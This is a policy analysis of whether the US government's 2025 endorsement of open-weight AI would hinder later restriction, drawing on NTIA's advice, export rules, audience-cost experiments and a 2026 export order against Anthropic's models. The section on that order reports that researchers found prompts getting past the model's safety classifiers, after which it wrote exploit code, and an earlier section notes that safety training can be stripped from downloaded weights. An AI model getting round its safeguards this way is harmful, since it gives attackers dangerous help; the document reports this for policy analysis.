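# Does official endorsement of open-weight AI make later restriction harder?

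## What open weights are, and the two views of official endorsement

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. In July 2025 the White House endorsed the practice in its AI Action Plan, which called for leading open models "founded on American values" (FedScoop, 2025).

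An official endorsement is a government's public statement that a technology is good for the country and deserves encouragement. Open models keep improving, and a future one might give a novice real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A government that had endorsed open models and then wanted to stop further releases would be acting against its own advice. The lock-in view is that the endorsement would make this harder, because companies, users and officials would by then have come to rely on it. The reversal view is that governments quickly drop a position on a technology once something goes wrong, whatever they said before. The US record of 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence, as do three older technologies that governments promoted, or freed from control, before they had reason to reconsider: encryption, civil nuclear exports and German nuclear power.

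### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They set how the model prioritises different parts of its input and so define how it behaves, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. Finding the right numbers takes an enormous amount of computing, but they can then be copied as easily as any other large file. People often call models with published weights "open source", which is slightly misleading because many developers withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from what is published.

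Users of a closed model never hold the model file. They send requests to the developer's service, and the developer decides what comes back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what this arrangement lets the developer do: watch how people use the model, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), strip out the safety training, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into a program that acts on its own, and pass it on, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

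Licences do little to control how open models are used. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's open models were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it. They add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes open-weight releases as irreversible.

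Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses this example to show that a downloadable model can be much harder to use for a small hospital, say, than for a national laboratory. This gap shrinks as people make smaller derivatives and hardware gets cheaper, so publication is better understood as permanently giving everyone the option to use the model than as letting everyone use it immediately.

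### Changing a position and changing its effects

A government can change its position on open models in a day. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded that same month the AI safety order Joe Biden had signed in 2023. But a restriction, whether legal or practical, can limit only future releases, not files that people have already copied, and a government can enforce it only against developers within its reach. *Policy Approaches*, from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied open weights under Biden, makes the point that if other capable countries do not restrict their own developers, the risks persist whatever the United States does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption more than to centrifuges. Inspectors can find and count centrifuges but not copies of a file that spreads instantly, so the paper argues that controls on computing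 hardware are more promising.

A late restriction could still delay access to a dangerous model, but the delay may be longer for defenders than for attackers. Commey's paper models the choice between withholding such a model and publishing it. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminals, may steal the weights, use a comparable foreign release, or resort to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Defenders, who are scattered across many organisations, have fewer ways to get a substitute. If attackers succeed at a yearly rate *a* and defenders at a yearly rate *d*, their waiting times are random and average 1/*a* and 1/*d* years, so withholding gives attackers a head start exactly when *a* is larger than *d*. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.70, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average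 and defenders about 1.43. These rates are assumptions, and the real ones could favour either side. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, because withholding also keeps the model from opportunists, who would misuse only what is free and easy to get, and publication cannot be reversed.

How much time is at stake depends partly on how closely open models follow closed ones. Commey reports that evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 found leading open-weight systems on a par in cyber tasks with closed systems released four to seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests in 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. These results come from one evaluator and cover only cyber tasks. Suppose a government sets a danger threshold, a level of capability above which an unrestricted release counts as unsafe. If the lag is roughly right, the government has about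 half a year between seeing a closed model pass that threshold and an open model doing the same.

The *International AI Safety Report* discusses judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Applied consistently, this standard makes later releases easier to justify, since every capable model in circulation lowers the risk that the next one adds. An endorsement that speeds up releases could therefore make restriction harder to justify, even if no official felt bound by it.

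### The lock-in view, step by step

The political version of the argument has several steps, and each should leave traces.

Endorsement could make later restriction harder by publicly committing officials to a position. Having told companies and voters that open models are good for the country, they would have to explain what changed in order to restrict them. If this happens, opponents of a restriction should quote the endorsement in the later debate, and officials who favour the restriction should spend effort showing that they have not contradicted it. If nobody mentions the endorsement, it probably did not constrain anyone.

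Next, the people who gain from the endorsement organise. Political scientists call the wider process policy feedback, in which a policy creates groups that benefit from it and then defend it. Pierson (1993) synthesised the idea from books on welfare states, economic ideas and institutions, when most research on it was anecdotal. His article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*, describes two main mechanisms. Policies give political actors resources and incentives, and they supply information and cues that encourage people to interpret politics in a particular way. Unlike a pension scheme, which works powerfully through money, an endorsement with little money attached has to work mostly through cues. This fits the view in *The White House's plan for open models*, Interconnects' commentary on the 2025 plan, that the executive branch has few levers for spending or rule-making here but sends important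 signals to the rest of government and the private sector.

Open-weight AI certainly has a lobby. The venture capital firm a16z wants policymakers to protect open-source tools from "undue restraints" and to promote their use, but investors with money in open models would want that anyway. Evidence of feedback from the endorsement would be a change after it, such as new coalitions, more lobbying, companies publishing models after keeping them closed, or letters to Congress that cite the government's own words. If the lobby was just as busy beforehand, its activity reflects the industry's interests and is very little evidence of feedback.

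Users also come to depend on the technology. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 79 percent of developers build with open models. The same article puts the open models' share at about a third of the work and four percent of the money. Some users have strong reasons for choosing open models. When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, in July 2026, the company's responders first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to process real attack code. They finished the analysis on their own copy of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Commey cites the episode as evidence that provider safeguards can hinder defenders.

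If users outside the AI business, such as hospitals, banks or government agencies, depend on open weights, they should object to proposed limits. But this step is weaker for weights than for most technologies, because a hospital that runs an open model keeps it after a ban on new releases and loses only the successors, whereas a pensioner loses the pension when the government abolishes the scheme.

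Finally, the people who write rules treat the endorsement as settled and exempt open models. The 2026 US testing framework contains such an exemption. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against it but concedes that a ban on models that fail a review would need some way to restrict access to open ones. An exemption makes later restriction harder than a speech does, because removing it means reopening the rule, and those who benefit from it have something specific to defend. The evidence for this step would be drafters who cite the endorsement as their reason, followed by resistance when anyone tries to remove the exemption. Drafters might equally exempt open models because nobody knows how to test a model with no single operator, in which case the endorsement did not cause the exemption.

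*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains how steps like these can become harder to reverse over time. It describes path dependence as a process of increasing returns, in which each move along a path raises the benefit of continuing relative to switching. Developers learn the tools, companies build products on them, and other companies build on those products, so switching becomes harder every year. The theory predicts that restriction should be fairly easy in the months after an endorsement and much harder ten years later, which later sections can check. The US experience since July 2025, a little over a year, is therefore a weak test, and a quick reversal within that time would not refute the lock-in view.

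No author seems to have made the full argument that endorsing open weights makes later restriction harder, but parts of it are in print. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of early congressional hearings on AI, draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that a society has the most freedom when it first introduces a technology, and that its choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the history of the internet, that early technical decisions can persist even as risks emerge. Winner was concerned with equipment and investment, and the California example concerns design. Neither addresses whether a government's praise alone can start this process, and no one seems to have defended that part of the argument.

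Feedback does not always protect the policy that produced it. A policy can also cause problems and create opponents, who also organise. Developers of closed models compete with open-weight models that are free to download, and security officials have reason to dislike weights they cannot recall.

### The reversal view

An endorsement has almost no legal effect. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules in July 2025 and found no enforceable US framework for developing or releasing open-weight models, so the White House had no legal protection to extend, and a policy paper gives no company a right to publish. The more serious legal obstacle to restriction is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Some commenters told NTIA that it covers the sharing of weights, as some courts have accepted for open-source software. Developers could make that argument even if no president had ever mentioned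 open models, so a restriction that failed in court would not necessarily have failed because of the endorsement.

Governments can also act quickly. An agency can tell a company by letter that an item now needs an export licence, and a president can sign an order within a day. US policy on AI has changed quickly in recent years. Besides Trump's rescission of the Biden order, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw a rule on exports of advanced chips before companies had to comply with it, and in January 2026 it moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. But all of these changes loosened controls, and companies seldom oppose looser controls, so the changes are weak evidence that a government would move as fast to restrict an industry it has praised.

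An incident would make it do so, meaning a visible harm or near miss that puts the technology on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland gave the standard account in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a "focusing event" as something sudden and fairly rare that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Officials and established interests can't manage the news in advance, and groups that had been losing the argument get a hearing. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took less than a year and a half to pass an oil pollution law on which it had been stuck for over a decade. In Birkland's account, a disaster leads to a law only if somebody is organised and ready to use the opening, and few groups were organised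 around hurricanes, despite the damage they did.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* applies the same idea to open models, warning that "one misuse could end openness altogether". This may overestimate how visible the misuse would be. A closed model's developer has logs, but if someone plans an attack with an open model on a private computer, nobody else has a record of it. Investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, or that the attacker used one at all. Policymakers would then be responding to a crime or an epidemic, with open weights as one of several possible causes.

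The American endorsement is also easier to reverse because it rests on national values, and some models don't fit them. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) traces the plan's support for open models to the wish to challenge China's lead in them. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) adds that members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. An official who holds to the reasoning of July 2025 can oppose a Chinese open model because it is Chinese, or an American one because it has become dangerous or mainly helps a rival, and can present either decision as consistent with the original policy. An endorsement of openness in general, for the sake of science or free inquiry, would leave much less room for such reversals.

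### What it costs to go back on a statement

Researchers have directly tested only the step in which officials bind themselves, and they studied it in wars rather than software. In 1994, James Fearon set out the theory of audience costs, which holds that a leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down loses standing at home. Because this loss is known in advance, the threat is more believable. These costs are hard to find in history because leaders avoid threats they expect to regret, so the most damaging reversals rarely happen.

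Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the problem by running experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out from the start, others that he had threatened to intervene and then did not. The outcome for the invaded country was the same, so any extra disapproval in the second group came from the broken threat. Tomz found this extra disapproval across a wide range of conditions. When asked why they disapproved, 72 percent of respondents cited the president's inconsistency, his "saying one thing and doing another". The share falls to 61 percent excluding respondents who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation.

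Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that respondents punished a president less for backing down when he said new information had changed his mind. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) is closer to the question of open models because it also tests a broken promise to do nothing. The researchers divided 2,226 people into six groups of 365 to 378. The president either promised to stay out of a conflict or threatened to send troops, then either kept his word or did the opposite. In two of the groups where he changed course, he cited new information. Without that explanation, respondents punished both reversals, but they punished the abandoned threat more than the broken promise. New information reduced the punishment for breaking the promise, and it led respondents to reward the president who abandoned a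 threat.

A government that praises open models and later restricts them resembles the president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. On that analogy, it should expect a fairly small penalty, but also expect a new intelligence finding or test result to reduce that penalty less than one might think. Citing the national interest may also help. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a survey experiment on the same theory, found that both Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty for a reversal by citing America's interest, a justification the 2025 endorsement already contains.

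The analogy is loose, though, because an endorsement is a weaker commitment than a promise. The experiments also pointed out a contradiction that people might otherwise never notice, and they concerned invasion, which voters care about far more than model weights. Scholars who have studied real crises rarely find audience costs, and they have found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By the same reasoning, voters who are nervous about AI would be unlikely to punish a president for restricting it. The case for lock-in therefore rests mainly on the companies, investors and developers that relied on the endorsement, because they could resist a reversal with lawyers and campaign money that most voters lack.

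### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to the American events of 2025 and 2026 and to the older technologies.

- Who endorsed what? A speech, a funded programme and an exemption written into law bind to very different degrees, and the reasons that officials gave decide which later restrictions they can call consistent.
- Who gained, and did they organise because of the endorsement or were they organised already?
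- What was the trigger for restriction? It may have been an accident, an attack, a test result or a rival's success. In some cases there was a trigger and no restriction followed, which is at least as informative.
- How fast did the government act, counted from the trigger? For open models the yardstick is the lag of some months between closed and open systems. A response that takes two years may be quick by the standards of legislation and still arrive after several generations of models.
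- What stayed out of reach? Published weights are an extreme example, but exported reactors and trained engineers do not come home on request either, and a government can reverse its policy completely while most of what the policy released remains in other hands.

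## The 2025 AI Action Plan and what it committed the government to

The White House published the AI Action Plan, written by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on 23 July 2025. The plan's endorsement of open models is eight sentences long and is followed by five recommended actions. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan's key proposals were only proposals and covered only what federal agencies could do. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, also called the plan's goals nonbinding. The endorsement can therefore constrain later decisions only through its wording or through what agencies did afterwards.

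### The eight sentences

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an archive copy of the full text. The White House begins by treating open-source and open-weight models together, then makes an economic case for them. It argues that startups can adapt open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments often hold sensitive data they cannot send to such a provider, and that academics need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

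The academic research argument for open models supports only some of the models the White House is praising, since many come without their training data. The Interconnects commentary, whose author helped write the research institute Ai2's submission, therefore prioritizes better fully open models. Without them, academics could have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study. The commentary also notes that most startups using open models build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, so in 2025 much of the benefit to American startups came from a Chinese company.

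The fifth sentence is the boldest: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." The White House does not define those values, and the nearest explanation is in the preceding part of the plan, on free speech. That part recommends that federal agencies buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias" and that the government check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. "Values" in this sense concerns what a model tells its users, so a model could meet the standard and still write working attack code for anyone who asked. The phrase gives officials a reason to limit a censored Chinese model, but very little help in stopping an American company from publishing a dangerous one.

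The plan's strategic case is that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and "for that reason" have "geostrategic value". An official could use this wording to justify dropping openness if it mainly helped a rival, but the same reasoning also works against restriction. If American companies stopped publishing open models while Chinese companies continued, the United States would lose the influence the White House wanted, and the loss would grow as the Chinese models improved.

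According to the last sentence, whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should create a supportive environment for open models. This describes the existing position, but it is also the sentence that a later limit on releases would most plainly contradict. An official could reply that "fundamentally" states the ordinary rule and that a dangerous model is an exception. However, none of the eight sentences mentions an exception or a risk.

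### The five recommended actions

None of the five actions binds a company, and the White House attached no budget or deadline to any of them. Only one mentions open models. Under it, NTIA would bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them, which takes little more than staff time.

The most detailed action concerns the cost of computing power. Buyers who need a lot of it must often sign long contracts with large cloud providers, which most academics and many startups can't afford. The White House wants several agencies to work with industry on a market where buyers could rent computing power at short notice or fix a price in advance, as commodity buyers do. Such a market depends more on willing traders than on public money, and the plan gives no agency the power to make anyone trade.

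Two more actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives academics computing time, data and access to models. The White House wants more partnerships with technology companies and a lasting organisation to run the programme. Both need money or donated resources. The remaining action is a new national strategy for federal AI research, which is expensive to carry out, though not to write.

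The NAIRR work has the clearest record of delivery, although Interconnects noted the day the plan was published that this work was already largely under way. The National Science Foundation, which runs the pilot, invited proposals for an operations centre later in 2025. There is little evidence that agencies carried out the other three actions.

Even if the government had fully carried out the five actions, they would have fallen short of "leading open models". Interconnects points out that NAIRR gives small amounts of computing to many researchers, while training a strong model takes a great deal of it in one place. Direct federal money for building open models came separately. The five actions are also unlikely to create groups with a reason to defend open weights, which policy feedback theory would require. Universities that receive computing time and startups that rent chips more cheaply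 would keep those benefits even if the government restricted the release of dangerous models.

On the day of the launch, Trump also signed three executive orders putting parts of the plan into effect. According to CSET, they dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and perceived ideological bias in models that the government buys. None was specifically about open models. The export order required the commerce secretary to set up a programme within 90 days.

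### What NTIA had advised in 2024

Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights, and the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept or promote them, and recommended monitoring.

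NTIA proposed monitoring in three steps. The government would collect evidence on what models could do, including closed models, whose abilities suggest what open ones will be able to do later. It would compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold and the added risks clearly outweighed the added benefits, the government would consider acting, possibly by restricting access to weights. NTIA also wanted the government to measure the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, because a restriction works best before any open model has the ability.

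An appendix to the report shows how this might work for weapons. It uses two indicators: how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a specialty supplier that sells without legal limits, the suggested response is for the government to consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the suggestion is to do nothing. NTIA offered this as an illustration of the process and left the real thresholds to specialists.

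The option to restrict open-weight models was weaker in practice than on paper. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and its recommendations were not binding. Trump then rescinded the order that had commissioned NTIA's report.

NTIA was also friendlier to openness than the word "monitor" suggests. Its press release described the advice as "embracing openness," and its report suggested subsidies for open models, naming NAIRR as a promising example. But the report also weighed the drawbacks of actively promoting openness, the policy the White House would adopt a year later. NTIA warned that doing so could worsen many of the risks and leave the government less able to understand them.

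### The diffusion rule and the weights it left out

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also contained the first American export controls on model weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that a company would need a licence to send certain closed weights to any country. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

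The rule did not cover published weights. It controlled closed models only if training them took at least 10^26 operations or as many as the most computing-intensive published model, whichever was larger. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. Each sufficiently large open release would have loosened the control on closed models automatically, without any official deciding that they had become safer. Counting operations is also a rough measure of danger. NTIA had already warned that such numbers go out of date, giving the example of a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that beat an older one with 70 billion on several tests.

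BIS left out published weights because American export rules generally do not apply to published software and technology. This matters for the lock-in view because the exemption existed six months before the White House endorsed open weights, and it came from an administration that companies saw as less friendly to open models, as Semafor reported. A similar exemption in a later rule may therefore follow from the older principle rather than from the endorsement.

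The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to the law firm Steptoe. BIS said in its announcement that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. ArentFox Schiff had expected no such change soon, because the new administration was full of officials who were tough on China, but it took four months. The change did not affect published weights, which the rule had never covered.

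A year after the government dropped the control on closed weights, the rule was still on the books. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO found that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Its decision appears in the Senate record of 18 May 2026, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the order not to enforce the rule as a rule in itself, which brings it under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. Enforcing the original rule again would not have restricted open models.

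### From "monitor" to "encourage"

Both administrations left developers free to publish weights, and both wanted to help researchers get computing power. They differed in their reasons and in what would happen if a model turned out to be dangerous.

| | NTIA, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases at the time | No restriction | No restriction |
| Main reasoning | Weigh added risks against added benefits | Innovation, adoption and influence abroad |
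| Who decides on a release | The developer, unless a risk threshold is crossed | The developer |
| Government testing | Leads to a decision on whether to act | No stated link to release |
| Condition for restriction | Thresholds, still to be set | None |

The White House kept the testing but no longer tied restrictions to the results. In a separate part of the plan, it acknowledged that the most powerful models may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate such models with their developers. Its reasoning resembled NTIA's, except that NTIA had treated closed models as a preview of open ones, while the White House treated American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. But the White House did not say what CAISI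 should do if a test showed that a model about to be published could help someone build a weapon.

To reduce biological risk, the White House recommended requiring every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. This is consistent with NTIA's earlier work, in which the agency listed controls on materials as an alternative to controls on weights. Such controls would not stop a cyberattack, which needs no materials.

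No federal text published since July 2025 appears to name a condition for withdrawing support from open models. The government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 was the obvious place for one, but it exempts open models, and the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

The plan set no threshold for restricting open models, so companies cannot claim that the government promised to leave alone any model below one. But officials who wanted to act would have to choose a threshold, defend it and show that a model had crossed it, while the model's developer argued against them. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so that delay could use up most of the time available. A threshold agreed beforehand would also let a president present a restriction as carrying out existing policy, which should be politically easier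 than reversing it. On balance, the omission probably makes restriction harder, even if no company ever quotes the endorsement.

### How people received it

Early reaction was largely positive. CSET thought this might be because the White House had adopted so many ideas from the most prominent respondents to its request for comments. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, called the support for open models one of the most striking departures from Biden's policy. It argued mainly that most people in poorer countries will probably get AI through open systems, and that those countries might turn to Chinese models if the United States restricted its own unnecessarily. This leaves open which restrictions would be necessary.

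Much of the business praise for the plan was about things other than open weights. In statements collected by The American Presidency Project, the chief executive of the software company Box welcomed the removal of roadblocks, the chip designer Arm praised faster data-centre construction and exports, and the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, highlighted infrastructure and permits. Companies like these gained a good deal from the plan and would lose little if a later government limited the publication of weights.

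Critics worried more about China and America's allies than about dangerous releases. Semafor reported that American startups' use of DeepSeek's open model had disturbed US officials. Chatham House saw an opportunity for countries such as Britain to build on American open models, but noted that the White House had not called for global cooperation on AI safety or security. That omission matters for later restriction, which would need other countries to join in. The Interconnects commentary welcomed the plan, but its main reservation was that the plan did not address immigration, without which it said American AI research would struggle.

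### Whether the resistance came first

Open-model companies and their investors were fighting restrictions before the White House endorsed open models. Their largest campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

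Publishers of open weights objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's machines and should not be held responsible for what strangers did with them. Legislators addressed some of these objections by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a covered model responsible for the result. Meta and a16z still opposed the bill. OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also opposed it, so the opposition was not only about open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, ten months before the federal plan. He said it judged models by their size and cost and could miss smaller, equally dangerous ones.

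The federal record looks similar. Hugging Face and others commented to NTIA in early 2024. When NTIA published its report that July, the Open Technology Institute, a digital rights programme, welcomed its approach in New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). Semafor traces Meta's publicity campaigns for open models to the impression that the Biden administration was unfriendly to such models. The White House later received more than 10,000 responses to its request for comments on the AI Action Plan, and according to CSET, prominent respondents' proposals included support for open models.

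So the lobby helped to produce the endorsement, and fear of restriction seems to have mobilised the lobby more than official praise did. This weakens the claim that endorsement creates resistance to restriction. Endorsement could still have a smaller effect, strengthening an existing lobby that can now quote the government in its favour. The industry's open letter during the July 2026 dispute over Chinese models is a better test of that effect because it came after the endorsement.

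Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in March 2025 that the company would release an open-weight language model. The AI Action Plan therefore probably did not prompt the two such models that OpenAI published on 5 August, thirteen days after the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, who had campaigned for open models for years, wrote a week after the plan that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

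## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's closed models

Less than eleven months after the White House published the Action Plan, the same administration made Anthropic, a leading American developer, switch off its two newest models. Both models were closed, so the case is only indirect evidence about open weights. It does show that officials who disliked regulation could act quickly, through an export order, once a model alarmed them.

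### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

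The safeguards depend heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past them, and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House.

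Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic logged receipt of a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Public access to Fable 5 ended at about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

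Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

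Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The public still could not use Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

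As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the order if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the new classifier also stops more harmless coding requests than the old one.

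### Security or politics

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not say what had persuaded him of this. The public explanation came from David Sacks, who had already left his post as Trump's AI adviser. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the flaw, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly, and he denied that it was connected to the administration's earlier quarrel with the company.

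The main reason to suspect political pressure is Anthropic's dispute with the government. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The two sides were still in court over the dispute in June. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber abilities.

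Anthropic's technical evidence also makes the order look excessive. The company repeated Amazon's tests on weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the code for the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick offered no evidence against it in his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he also did not explain which military uses the models would make possible.

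Some evidence also supports the government's side. The warning came from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Semafor had also reported that officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. The government's treatment of OpenAI is probably the most useful evidence, because it does not depend on what anyone said about their motives. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, so the concern was not confined to a company the administration disliked. Although OpenAI received a request rather than an order, Sacks said that Anthropic had also received a request first.

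The most likely explanation is that officials' alarm was real, and that the quarrel made them more willing to use a harsh measure before checking how serious the flaw was. If so, they would act somewhat more slowly against a developer they got on with than this case suggests.

### A licence rule for one company

Lutnick could act the same day because Congress had already given his department the power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad. Under the department's existing rules, BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the published draft and comment period that a new general rule normally requires. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

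Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and some of Anthropic's own researchers, though it did not formally forbid Americans from using the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew a ban on foreigners would force the company to shut out everyone, and that they used the export rules as a licensing system for AI.

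The legal case for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds that Lutnick relied on:

- A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.
- A section of the export rules allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

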